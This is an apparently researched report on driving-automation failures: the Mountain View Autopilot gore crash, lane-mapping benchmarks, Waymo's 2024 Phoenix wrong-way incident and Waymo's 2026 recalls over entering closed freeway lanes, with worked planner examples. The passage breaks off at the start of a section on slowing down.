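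The NTSB concluded that Tesla's Autopilot system steered into the gore because of "system limitations". It also found that the driver didn't respond, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and trusted Autopilot too much. Tesla's weak monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, according to the NTSB.

GlobalSpec reports that Tesla's software changes after the crash included better recognition of "poor and faded lane markings", so worn lines may have played a part, although the NTSB did not mention faded paint in its statement of probable cause. Tesla also made its hands-off warnings more immediate and added a system to detect drivable space.

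Human drivers had crashed at the site too. The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) reports that a Toyota Prius had entered the same gore 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph. Its driver survived because a crash cushion in front of the barrier absorbed much of the impact. Nobody had replaced the cushion by the time the Tesla hit it. Vehicles had struck the cushion at this site at least five times in three years, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit cushion in the district. The layout may have misled some of those drivers, although people also hit barriers because they are tired, drunk or late to choose an exit.

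### How a gore can look like a lane

A basic lane follower finds the painted lines on either side of the car and steers toward the midpoint between them. The following example shows how this can fail at a left exit. Its measurements are invented, and it is not a reconstruction of Tesla's software.

1. The car is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, so it is 1.8 metres from the line on each side.
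2. The line on its left splits in two. The right branch continues as the edge of the car's lane, and the left branch becomes the edge of the exit lane. The gore opens up between them.
3. The right branch is faint, so the software follows the left one. When the gore is 1.2 metres wide, the software measures a lane of 4.8 metres and steers for its midpoint, which is 0.6 metres too far left.
4. When the gore is 3.6 metres wide, the midpoint lies on top of the faint branch, and the car straddles it.
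5. The car drifts a little further, and the camera now picks up the faint branch on the car's right. The software takes it for the right edge of the lane. The two branches are as far apart as the edges of an ordinary lane, so the car centres itself between them and heads for the barrier.

A lane-width check could catch the error early, while the supposed lane is 5 to 7 metres wide. Later, the same check would increase the software's confidence in the error, because the gore is by then as wide as a real lane.

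### What a map or a second hypothesis would add

A lane graph of this exit would show two lanes separating, with no lane between them, so a planner that compared its path with the graph would detect that the path matched neither lane. This check requires a position accurate to well within a lane's width, and ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres. Even a crude map that shows a left exit ahead would help, because the software could allow for a split in the left line.

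The software could also keep two hypotheses, one in which the left branch marks the lane's left edge and one in which the right branch does. The line on the car's right is the same in both. If the car stays 1.8 metres from that line, it is in the middle of its lane if the right branch is the edge, and only off-centre in a wide lane if the left branch is. This is a contingency plan with a safe first step. As the car moves forward, the gap between the branches keeps growing. Ordinary lanes rarely double in width, so updating by Bayes' rule would make it increasingly likely that the gap is a gore.

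This works only if the software has detected both branches or has other evidence of a possible split. If it detects a single line with high confidence from the camera images, it has no second hypothesis to keep, and a map is the better safeguard.

ABC7 News reports that the Tesla had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips and that the driver had taken over to stay in the lane. A record of those corrections could also have helped, because it would have marked the exit as a place where Autopilot did not read the lines reliably.

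### Whether the dashboard shows that the lines are lost

Drivers can supervise lane keeping better if the car shows when it has lost the lines. Yang, Ding and colleagues tested how well the dashboard does this in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026). They used 39,800 seconds of driving on real roads in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. A separate camera system on the windscreen viewed the same road and gave its own confidence rating for the lane lines.

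It's hard to know whether a camera should have been able to see the lines in any given second. Yang and colleagues treated poor visibility as a hidden state and estimated it from three imperfect signals: the dashboard status, the separate camera's confidence and the driver's steering. Their statistical method, a latent-class model, estimates how reliable each signal is from the pattern of agreement among them. It assumes that the signals' errors are independent once the true state is known.

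The dashboard showed the lane as lost in only 47% of the seconds when the lines were hard to see, while the separate camera had low confidence in 80% of them. Honda's display showed the loss in 79% of these seconds, compared with 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai, though the Honda data came from a single model. When the separate camera's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the dashboard showed no loss half the time. When it did show one, it usually did so immediately.

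Worn paint affected the makes differently:

| Signal | Clear lines | Faded lines |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota display reports lane lost | 31% of seconds | 21% |
| Hyundai display reports lane lost | 14% | 23% |
| Honda display reports lane lost | 5% | 9% |
| Separate camera has low confidence | 8% | 13% |

Toyota's display switched to "not detected" about as often on faded lines as on clear ones, but seemed to switch back sooner on faded lines. That would explain why Toyota's figure makes its cameras look better at detecting faded lines than clear ones. A low share of time in the "not detected" state is therefore poor evidence that a car detects lane lines well.

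The riskiest moments came when the display showed a detected lane, the separate camera had low confidence and the driver was not steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more than when the display and the camera both indicated a visible lane. Drivers were already steering in 78% of the seconds when the display failed to show a problem, which limits the danger.

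The recordings came from a collection of difficult drives, so these problems should be less common in everyday driving. The separate camera can also be wrong, and glare could affect both cameras at once, which would break the assumption of independent errors. Even a perfect display of this kind might not have helped at Mountain View, because it shows only whether the car has found lines. A lane follower in a gore may detect two lines clearly but fail to detect that they don't enclose a lane.

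### Shadows, glare and worn paint

Older lane detectors searched an image for sharp edges and straight lines. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) notes that shadows, changing light and worn paint easily disrupt these methods. Neural networks do better because they learn what lanes look like as a whole, but the paper adds that these networks locate lines without measuring how worn or broken the lines are. A separate measure of paint quality could show road agencies where to repaint, and a planner could use it to decide how much to trust a line.

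Other marks on the road can look like paint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, built a test with 14 kinds of misleading scene, including shadows, reflections and tyre marks. They made 94 three-dimensional scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, changing one factor at a time and varying its severity. The lane detectors were trained on 40,000 clean images and tested on 50,292 images.

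On average, the misleading scenes reduced the detectors' accuracy by 5.27% and their F1 score, which reflects both missed lines and false detections, by 10.49%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.20%. Zhang and colleagues also had two driving systems steer a simulated car through such scenes, and some of the resulting errors led to crashes. Training on hard examples improved the lane detectors' robustness by 4.23%.

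Vision-language models seemed less affected, with a drop of only 2.03% in their main score. But that score measures their written answers about the scene, so it can't be compared directly with a detector's error in placing a line. A model could describe a road correctly and still misplace the lane edge.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it can avoid some lighting problems. The method in *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (2025) uses lidar alone and reached an average F1 of about 81%. It still worked when glare, rain or darkness made the lines barely visible, but it had trouble where they were worn or missing, such as in merging zones. It could reconstruct lines up to 40 metres ahead, or 25 metres in bad weather. At the speed of the Mountain View crash, a car covers 40 metres in about 1.3 seconds.

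### How cameras build a lane map

A lane detector finds lane lines. An online mapping model also draws a small map of the surrounding road as the car drives, which reduces the need for a stored map.

*Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to map the road from camera images. A neural network turns the images from several cameras into numerical features and projects them onto a shared overhead view centred on the car. A second part of the network finds lane dividers, road edges and crossings in this view and draws each one as a series of connected points. Some models also draw lane centrelines. One model, StreamMapNet, retains information from earlier images, so it can keep a line on the map after a parked car blocks the view.

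The maps in the study covered 60 metres along the road and 30 metres across, with the car in the middle, so they extended only 30 metres ahead. A car at 71 mph covers that distance in less than a second. The data also contained little high-speed driving. Good results on this test are therefore more relevant to city streets than to a freeway exit.

Earlier models gave no measure of uncertainty about where the points lay, so other software had to treat every line as certain. Gu and colleagues made the network output two things for each coordinate of a point: its most likely position, μ, and a spread, b. If the true position is v, the training loss for that coordinate is:

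loss = log(2b) + |v − μ| / b

If a point is 0.5 metres out, a spread of 0.1 metres gives a loss of 3.4 because the network was far too confident. A spread of 2 metres gives 1.6, and a spread of 0.5 metres gives 1.0, the lowest possible loss for that error. Training therefore pushes the network towards a spread that matches its usual error.

The estimated spread grew with distance and where parked vehicles hid part of the road. At night, it was larger for pedestrian crossings but about the same for lane dividers, which often have reflective surfaces. Gu and colleagues left calibrating these estimates for later work, so a planner could not yet treat them as reliable probabilities.

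This form of uncertainty would also fit the gore example poorly, because it describes error around a single position, while the doubt in that example is about which of two branches is the edge of the lane.

### Using the uncertainty to predict traffic

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the extra information helped software predict where other road users would go, using nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. They tested 16 combinations by giving two prediction models, HiVT and DenseTNT, maps from four mapping models, with and without the uncertainty. Each prediction model was given two seconds of movement and produced six possible paths for the next three seconds. A prediction counted as a miss if even the best path ended more than 2 metres from the true position.

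Adding uncertainty helped in most cases. With HiVT and a mapping model called MapTR, the miss rate fell from 9.8% to 8.3%, a relative drop of 15%. DenseTNT also needed up to 50% fewer rounds of training, but its average error rose by 4% with one set of maps, and its miss rate rose from 15.2% to 15.9% with another. Adding uncertainty also lowered StreamMapNet's map score by about 10%.

MapTRv2 draws more accurate maps than MapTR, but predictions based on its maps were no better. Developers who choose a mapping model by its map score alone could therefore pick one that barely improves the rest of the car's software.

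Later work confirmed that the benefit of map uncertainty depends on how the predictor uses it. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that DenseTNT generally performed worse with earlier uncertainty methods than with no uncertainty information. Its own method also uses the vehicle's motion to determine how map uncertainty is used, and it improved almost every combination tested. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) separates uncertainty about a line's position from uncertainty about its type. In its examples, this keeps predicted paths inside the road even where lane information is unclear.

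These experiments are indirect evidence about lane choice because they measure how well software predicts the movement of other road users. A car could do that well and still misjudge the edge of its own lane.

### Scores on familiar streets

Mapping scores are now high. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images to the car's own sensor data, reached 84.9 out of 100 on the original nuScenes test. The score, mean average precision, rises when a model draws the right map elements in the right places and falls when it draws false ones. The earlier PriorDrive scored 80.5, even though it had a stored map with some errors.

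But many streets in the nuScenes test also appear in its training data, so a network can partly memorise where their lanes run. *ReSMap* acknowledges that this may make models look better at handling new places than they are. It also reports a test on geographically separate streets, where its method again did better than earlier ones.

Researchers can reduce the overlap by dividing the data by location. The regional division in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) cuts it to 11% for nuScenes and to zero for Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. *Inferring Driving Maps by Deep Learning-based Trail Map Extraction* (2025) cites a study in which most leading mapping models generalised poorly to separate areas. Some recent work, such as *MapLightning* (2026), uses geographically separate data as its main test.

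Which test is more useful depends on where the car will drive. A taxi company that drives the same streets every day can benefit from a network that has seen them before, but a privately owned car that may go anywhere needs one that scores well on unfamiliar roads. After a city repaints a street, a network that has memorised the old layout may still draw it. Neither kind of split tests for that unless the data include streets that have changed.

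### Matching signs to lanes

A lane map is incomplete without the rules for each lane. The OpenLane-V2 benchmark uses two sets of 1,000 scenes to test part of the task of mapping lanes and their rules. *Unified Modeling of Lane and Lane Topology for Driving Scene Reasoning* (2026) describes separate scores for finding lane centrelines, finding signs and signals, linking lanes to each other, and linking signs and signals to lanes, plus an overall score that combines all four.

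The benchmark checks centrelines at tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 metres. In the gore example, an error of 1.8 metres puts the car on top of a lane line, yet a centreline with that error would still pass at 2 and 3 metres. Some papers also leave signs out of their overall score. *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* (2026) bases its overall score only on centrelines and the links between them, so a high score would not show that a car can match a sign to the lane it controls.

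*Driving by the Rules* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes the harder MapDR benchmark, which contains more than 10,000 video clips from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, with over 18,000 rules. One sign, for example, reserves a lane for buses on workdays from 7:00 to 9:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00. The software has to extract the lane type, permitted vehicles, days and hours, then identify the lane on a local map. A car that reads the sign correctly but assigns it to the wrong lane could drive in the bus lane at 17:30 and avoid the lane it should be using.

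The table shows how often each system got the rule right, then how often it got both the rule and its lane right. The last row comes from *Reasoning to Regulate*, whose model writes out its reasoning before answering. The other rows come from Chang and colleagues.

| System | Rule correct | Rule and lane correct | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match text and choose the nearest lane | 18% | 5% | 0.035 |
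| Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, with lanes drawn on the image | 89% | 39% | 0.392 |
| RuleVLM, which adds a separate encoder for the lane map | 89% | 64% | 0.642 |
| Separate models for signs and lanes | 77% | 63% | 0.653 |
| *Reasoning to Regulate* | 88% | 72% | 0.723 |

Qwen-VL and RuleVLM read signs equally well, but RuleVLM was much better at finding the right lane because it received the lane geometry in a more usable form. Adding written reasoning improved the overall result further but slightly reduced accuracy on the rules. Working out where a rule applies is therefore the main difficulty. Even the best system in the table got more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

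MapDR provides the sign's location and the nearby lanes, but a car on the road has to find both, which makes its task harder. A taxi company can make the task easier by checking the rules in advance and storing them on its map. The results are a strong argument against relying on these models alone to read an unfamiliar sign.

A car may read a rule correctly and still not obey it. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) has a planner drive in simulation and checks whether it obeys 34 signs. The benchmark is based on Russian traffic rules, but on average 92% of the signs have equivalents in other countries that follow the same international convention.

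### Temporary and conflicting markings

One roadworks scenario in *GeoDrive-Bench*, set in China, shows both cones and old lane markings, and the expected answer is to prioritize the temporary markings. A car could detect all the old lines accurately and still drive into the roadworks by following them.

*WZPlanner* (2026) predicts the boundary of the work zone separately from the lane lines, along with possible paths through the zone. Its training data have separate labels for the two because cones and barriers may not line up with the paint. A planner can then give the temporary boundary priority over the permanent line, which it can't do if the software has merged them into a single lane edge.

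Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded 32 kilometres of driving through a motorway construction site where traffic crossed to the other carriageway. They also built 24 simulated scenarios, half of them with a vehicle ahead that hides signs and barriers. The simulation can change the signs and the colour of the temporary lines to match six sets of national or regional standards. This matters because a network trained on one country's yellow temporary lines may misread another country's orange or white ones.

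Xie and colleagues tested how well systems detected vehicles and barriers and planned a path. Real roadworks data improved performance most, and simulated scenes added a smaller gain. At night, lidar gave the best detection when the systems trained only on real data. But the recordings had no reference map of the lanes, so the researchers removed the mapping part of both planners they tested. The results therefore don't show whether a car can tell a temporary line from an old one. The real training and test clips also came from the same construction corridor, which makes the test easier than a new site would be.

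### What an average score hides

Rare road layouts have little effect on a model's average score. The OpenLane-V2 set used in *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* has about 4,800 validation frames. If ten of them showed a gore with one faint edge, a model that misread all ten would lose only about 0.2 percentage points, assuming every frame counted equally. Its developers might not notice the error, but a car that made it on the road could hit a barrier.

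Some situations may be too rare to test. Chang and colleagues report that MapDR has many bus lanes and turning lanes but few tidal-flow (reversible) lanes. A system could score well on it while often getting the direction of reversible lanes wrong. The maps in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) use 220 sign categories from German traffic law, but only 120 appear in the data. A high score on that dataset would give no direct evidence of how well a system handles the other 100.

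Averages also don't show where on the road network errors are concentrated. A commuter can pass the same misleading exit on 250 working days a year, while most other drivers never see it. Developers can find such weak points by reporting results for each layout and by checking places where drivers repeatedly take over. Zhang and colleagues reported results separately for their 14 kinds of misleading scene and so identified shadows as the worst problem for lane detectors.

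## Inconsistent construction signs on city streets: the 2024 Phoenix wrong-way case

Shortly after 11 a.m. on 19 June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix, Arizona, pulled over an empty Waymo taxi that had driven in an oncoming lane beside roadworks. The software had to return the car to the correct side of the road without human help, whereas a human driver was responsible for correcting the Tesla at Mountain View.

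### The officer's account and Waymo's

IoT World Today's *Phoenix Police Officer Bemused After Pulling Over Driverless Waymo Taxi* (2024) places the incident near Seventh Avenue and West Osborn Road and reports that no other vehicle was involved. The Independent's *Nobody’s home* describes body-camera video in which the officer walked up to the car, found nobody inside and said "Hi", and an automated voice replied that it was connecting to rider support. The officer told the support agent that the car had driven into oncoming lanes, and the agent promised to review the footage.

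The officer then told a passer-by that the car "was going eastbound in the westbound lanes", and added, "So I light it up and it takes off in the intersection." The police dispatch record, as quoted by Putman in *BWC*, describes the car as driving into oncoming traffic, running a red light and "freaking out".

Waymo told The Independent that the car encountered "inconsistent construction signage" and briefly entered an unoccupied oncoming lane. It was then blocked from returning to the correct lane for about 30 seconds. The company said the car moved forward a short distance and pulled into the next available parking lot to clear the intersection.

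| Moment | Police account | Waymo's account | Support for Waymo's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the lane | The car drove east in the westbound lanes at roadworks | Signs were inconsistent and the oncoming lane was empty | The officer confirms the lane and the roadworks; the rest is Waymo's word |
| Staying there | No explanation | Something blocked the way back for about 30 seconds | Waymo's word only |
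| Police lights come on | The car "takes off"; the dispatch record adds a red light | The car moved on to clear the intersection | Both describe the movement; the reason is Waymo's |
| Stopping | The car stopped and the officer spoke to support | The car pulled into a parking lot | The two accounts agree |

The video is good evidence of what the officer said, but according to news reports, it begins after the car had stopped. It therefore doesn't show the signs, the car entering the oncoming lane or whatever was in the way. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably check most of its own account, but it gave reporters a summary.

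News outlets disagree about what blocked the car. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police* reports Waymo's explanation that the officer blocked it, while heise's *Wrong-way driver* treats the signage as the obstacle. The most detailed account, from a named Waymo spokesperson in The Verge's *Police pulled over a Waymo car for driving in the oncoming lane*, is that the car spent about 30 seconds in the oncoming lane before the officer pulled up behind it. If so, the officer can't have caused the original delay. Cones, machinery or a queue of cars in the correct lane could have, but none of the reports identifies such an obstacle.

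It is also unclear whether the car ran a red light. Waymo doesn't mention one in its statement, as quoted by these outlets. The car was right to clear the junction if it had already passed the stop line when the light changed, but if it was still behind the line, it ran the light. The officer's phrase "in the intersection" fits either possibility.

No court examined these questions, because the police issued no citation. The dispatch record reads "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER". Arizona law lets officers ticket the company that owns a driverless car, but a Phoenix police spokesperson had earlier said that doing so was "not feasible", according to The Verge. The police later told FOX 10 Phoenix that they can cite Waymo but don't often need to.

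### What the software may have decided

Waymo's explanation identifies the misleading cue but doesn't explain how the cue led to the manoeuvre. At least two explanations fit the known facts.

The software may have been wrong about the lane's direction. Road crews sometimes send traffic across the centre line and mark a temporary lane on the other side with cones. If one sign or row of cones indicated such a diversion and another didn't, the software could have concluded that the westbound lane was now open to eastbound traffic. The planner would then have looked for a path in the wrong lane.

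The software may instead have identified the lane as one for oncoming traffic and used it anyway to get around an obstruction. Human drivers do this to pass a parked lorry, and Waymo's cars apparently can too. Eight days before the Phoenix stop, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how it defines the conditions under which its cars may use opposing lanes. Waymo's description of the lane as "unoccupied" might suggest a deliberate manoeuvre, but a spokesperson could have added that detail after watching the video.

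If the car mistook the lane's direction, it needs to read cones and temporary signs better or get map updates faster. A stricter test before the car leaves its lane would be the remedy if it did so deliberately.

It's also unclear whether the car asked for help. Heise concludes that remote staff "obviously" did not step in at the roadworks, but it infers this from the outcome. A remote worker could have seen the same confusing signs and given a wrong answer, or answered too late.

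### Getting back from the wrong lane

A car in a lane of oncoming traffic can stop, continue or cross back. None of these is safe in every situation, and the best choice can change within seconds.

Stopping gives other drivers more time. Suppose a car travelling at 20 mph in the wrong lane meets another at 35 mph, 80 metres away. They will meet in about 3.3 seconds if neither brakes. If the first car is already stationary, the other driver has about 5.1 seconds, and any impact is less severe. But a stationary car still blocks the lane, and the danger grows with time. If oncoming vehicles arrive at random at a rate of 300 an hour, the chance that at least one arrives during a stay of t seconds is:

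P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−300t/3600)

This probability is 34% for five seconds and would be 92% for the 30 seconds that Waymo reported in Phoenix. The traffic figures are invented, and a red light further up the road could hold vehicles back for part of that time, but the example shows why a lane that is empty when the car enters it may not stay empty.

Continuing can be sensible if the car can soon turn off into a driveway or side street, as it did into the parking lot in Phoenix. But moving forward raises the closing speed with oncoming traffic, and it may take the car through a junction where drivers turning into the road don't expect vehicles from that direction.

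A car in the wrong lane can cross back only if there is a gap in the cones and in the traffic, and a passable lane on the other side. At roadworks, part of the road surface may be missing. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11500* contains Waymo's account of a Phoenix crash in August 2025. A Waymo was driving through a construction zone in a lane marked by orange pylons when it approached a parked construction truck with a flashing arrow board. The Waymo hit a section of removed pavement at 13 mph, with no reported injuries. It was not recovering from a wrong lane, but a car that crossed back through cones could meet the same hazard.

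Oncoming drivers have to guess what the wrong-way car will do next, and they may move into its path just as it tries to return to the proper side. Another crash report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-11417*, describes a Waymo that faced a wrong-way passenger car on a divided road in Phoenix in July 2025. The Waymo braked and first steered left to avoid the car, but the two still collided, again with no reported injuries.

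Police lights make the choice harder. Drivers are normally expected to pull over promptly, but a car that does so in an oncoming lane stays in the path of traffic, even though that stop could count as a minimal risk condition. Waymo's reason for moving on to a safer place is therefore plausible, but an officer who sees the car do this may reasonably think it is fleeing.

Much of this difficulty could be avoided before the car leaves its lane. The earlier worked example gave wrong-way entry a fixed penalty of 1,000 units. A more realistic penalty would increase with the expected time in the oncoming lane and the chance that the car can't get back. A contingency plan could also require an escape route in every branch, so the car would enter the oncoming lane only if it could detect where its own lane resumed and had room to return. At roadworks with contradictory signs, the car may be unable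 to confirm these conditions. It could then wait behind the cones for remote assistance, which would delay traffic but keep the car out of the oncoming lane.

### The federal investigation

NHTSA had already opened a preliminary evaluation of similar behaviour, PE24016, on 13 May 2024, five weeks before the Phoenix stop (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2024). The evaluation covered an estimated 444 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency had 22 incident reports, 17 of them crashes, and none involved an injury.

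Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) extended the list to 31 incidents. Twenty came from crash reports that Waymo had to file with the agency, which the letter lists only by number. The other 11 came from public sources, mostly social media videos. In one, a Waymo drove in an opposing lane in San Francisco while overtaking vulnerable road users (people such as cyclists and pedestrians). In another, a car did so while trying to join traffic. Others involved a car on an unpaved area during roadworks and a line of cars that blocked a road or stopped among cones near a detour.

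NHTSA didn't publish the share of incidents that involved traffic control devices, but a rough count is possible. Six of the 11 incidents with descriptions seem to concern lane markings, roadworks, a reserved transit lane or a stop sign. According to Waymo's later recall filing, another seven incidents in the letter were collisions with chains or gates. In its June letter, NHTSA counts these barriers as traffic control devices when they control traffic on private property that the cars can reach. The total is six of 31 incidents (about 19%) without these collisions, or 13 (about 42%) if all seven count. Both figures depend on one-line descriptions, and some of the numbered crash reports may also belong in the count.

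In its June letter, NHTSA also widened the investigation, asking for any allegation of inappropriate driving in opposing lanes and for cases where a car responded wrongly to a traffic control device or to something it mistook for one. The request covered July 2021 to the end of June 2024, which included the Phoenix stop. NHTSA also asked how Waymo limits the effect of devices that someone moves after the company has mapped the area, a routine problem at roadworks.

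The agency closed the case on 25 July 2025 without further action. According to Asianet Newsable (2025), it had by then identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury. The agency had asked Waymo to search three years of records for a broad range of behaviour, so the increase from 22 incidents doesn't measure a change in how well the cars drove.

Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, reports that NHTSA closed the investigation on the basis of two Waymo recalls and its own analysis of the data. One recall followed a collision with a utility pole in May 2024. The other, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles and addresses collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had told NHTSA of nine collisions in addition to the seven in the agency's letter. None caused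 an injury. Waymo had finished updating the fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall.

Neither recall was about driving in an oncoming lane or inconsistent construction signs. Waymo may have improved its handling of both through ordinary software updates, and NHTSA may have seen evidence of this in the company's answers. But the closure alone is weak evidence that the Phoenix problem was solved. The barrier recall attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded, which leaves the cause unclear. A year later, Waymo recalled software over construction zones, but NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) concerns freeways.

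### Later episodes in Inglewood, Denver and Austin

Waymo cars repeatedly drove on the wrong side of city streets. In August 2024, two recent graduates encountered one driving towards oncoming traffic in Tempe, near Phoenix, and said it had a passenger inside (Buono, 2024, *Self-driving car filmed driving the wrong way down Tempe road*).

In June 2026, a driver in Inglewood, California, filmed a Waymo to the left of a double yellow line in heavy World Cup traffic. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) reports that the car stopped there and then cut in front of the driver to get back into the correct lane. Cutting in was risky, but it got the car out of the way of oncoming traffic. The report gives no cause. The car could have misinterpreted temporary event signs, or it could have tried to pass a queue that it mistook for parked vehicles.

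More is known about a case in Denver on 20 September 2026, when a Waymo entered a street that was closing for a farmers' market. According to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026), the market manager said that workers had moved the barricades aside to let vendors drive in, and the Waymo followed them. Other vehicles are often useful evidence of where a car may go, but these drivers had permission that the taxi lacked. Waymo said the car was already heading for an address on the street when the set-up began, and that its system recognised the situation and drove out. Both accounts could be true, and they explain how the car got in. They don't establish whether the car's software missed the closure, treated the gap as the end of the closure, or determined that the trip could continue. Nobody was hurt, and the manager said the car had not driven recklessly.

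In the Austin case, a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless taxi, posted photos in November 2026 showing one Waymo facing the Cybercab head-on and another behind it. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes the passenger as saying that the first Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane. Stopping prevented a collision, but the Cybercab couldn't move forward or back, so the first Waymo had to find another way out.

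The cause of the Austin incident is unknown. An outdated map, a misread lane line, a turn that swung too wide or bad advice from remote staff could each have led to the same photos. Identifying the cause would require the car's own records. For each incident on its 2024 list, NHTSA asked Waymo for video from before and after the event, the paths the software had planned, its predictions of other road users' movements, and recordings of any remote assistance. With the same kinds of records from the Austin car, an engineer could check whether it had the wrong direction stored for the lane, or had the right one but failed to follow its planned path.

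## Closed freeway lanes: Waymo's recalls and California's ban of 2026

Between April and November 2026, Waymo taxis entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Waymo issued two recalls over these entries, and California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo's recall filings give more detail about the causes than its short statements to reporters about the wrong-way cases on city streets.

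### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The first incidents that led to a recall happened five months later in Phoenix, and Waymo described them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures.

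On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles that had the fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a human driver. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the behaviour had caused no collisions or injuries.

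Thirteen is a minimum, because Waymo told NHTSA it had also considered "other events". But the 13 entries may come from only a few closures, since 12 of the entries happened on two days. Cars in one fleet run much the same software, so if one car misses a closure, the next is likely to miss it too. A Waymo can alert the others to a change in the road only if it detects the change.

### One passenger's account

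In ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade describes riding back to San Francisco on Highway 101 in May when his Waymo came to a construction zone with signs, lights and cones. The car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The taxi eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

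Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. He and his fiancé feared for their lives and took an Uber home. According to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, Waymo offered three free rides to a rider who had feared dying.

A passenger can't tell what the software calculated, but the attempts to merge that Slade described suggest that the planner was trying to route around other traffic before it chose the coned-off lane. The acceleration suggests that the software then treated the closed lane as an ordinary clear one. The Tesla at Mountain View also sped up when it no longer detected a car ahead.

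### Missing a closure and giving it too little weight

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could enter construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". For the Phoenix entries, the company wrote only that the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. For the Bay Area entries, it joined the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had each problem.

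If the software doesn't recognise a closure, the planner treats the lane as open, and nothing prompts the car to slow down or request help. The fault may lie in the cameras' view, in the software that interprets it or in a map that lists the ramp as open.

The car may detect a closure and still enter the lane if its software ranks the hazards wrongly. For example, a lorry might be merging into the car's lane, and the planner might penalise a possible collision with it much more heavily than driving past cones. The car's logs would then show a high probability that the lane is closed but too small a penalty for entering it, whereas a missed closure would appear as a low probability.

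### How a gap between cones can score as the safest path

Suppose a driverless taxi is driving at 55 mph in the middle lane of a freeway, and a crew has closed the left lane. The diagram shows the road from above, with traffic moving up the page. The layout and numbers in this example are invented.

| Distance ahead | Left lane (closed) | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | Workers and a parked truck, hidden by a bend | Queue | Queue |
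| 80 m | Empty road | Van braking hard | Lorry |
| 30 m | Gap between two cones | Empty road | Car |
| 0 m | Cone | **The taxi** | Car alongside |

The taxi can brake behind the van, squeeze in to the right or go left through the gap. The left lane is the only one where its sensors detect no vehicles.

Let a collision carry a penalty of 10,000 units. Braking has a 1% chance of a collision and adds 10 units for discomfort and delay, so its expected loss is 110. Moving right has a 3% chance of a collision, for a loss of 300. Going left has only a 0.1% chance of hitting anything the taxi can detect, which adds 10. The planner must also add the probability that the lane is closed, multiplied by the penalty for entering a closed lane:

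loss of going left = 10 + P(closed) × penalty for a closed lane

| Option | Closure missed: P = 2%, penalty 1,000 | Closure ranked too low: P = 99%, penalty 50 | Both correct: P = 99%, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake behind the van | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Move right | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Go left through the gap | 30 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Choice | Gap | Gap | Brake |

The taxi goes through the gap whenever the probability of a closure multiplied by its penalty is less than 100. With a penalty of 50, the taxi would go through even if it recognized every closure perfectly. With a probability of only 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000 to keep the taxi in its lane. A developer who fixes only the penalty or only the recognition may therefore find that the car still drives into closed lanes.

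Ranking the rules would not automatically solve the problem. If "avoid collisions" ranks above "stay out of closed lanes", and the planner counts only the vehicles it can detect, it still chooses the gap because that has the lowest visible risk. The workers are around the bend, and for now the cones are the taxi's only evidence of them, so the penalty for entering a closed lane has to account for dangers that the sensors can't yet detect.

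### Slowing down without stopping

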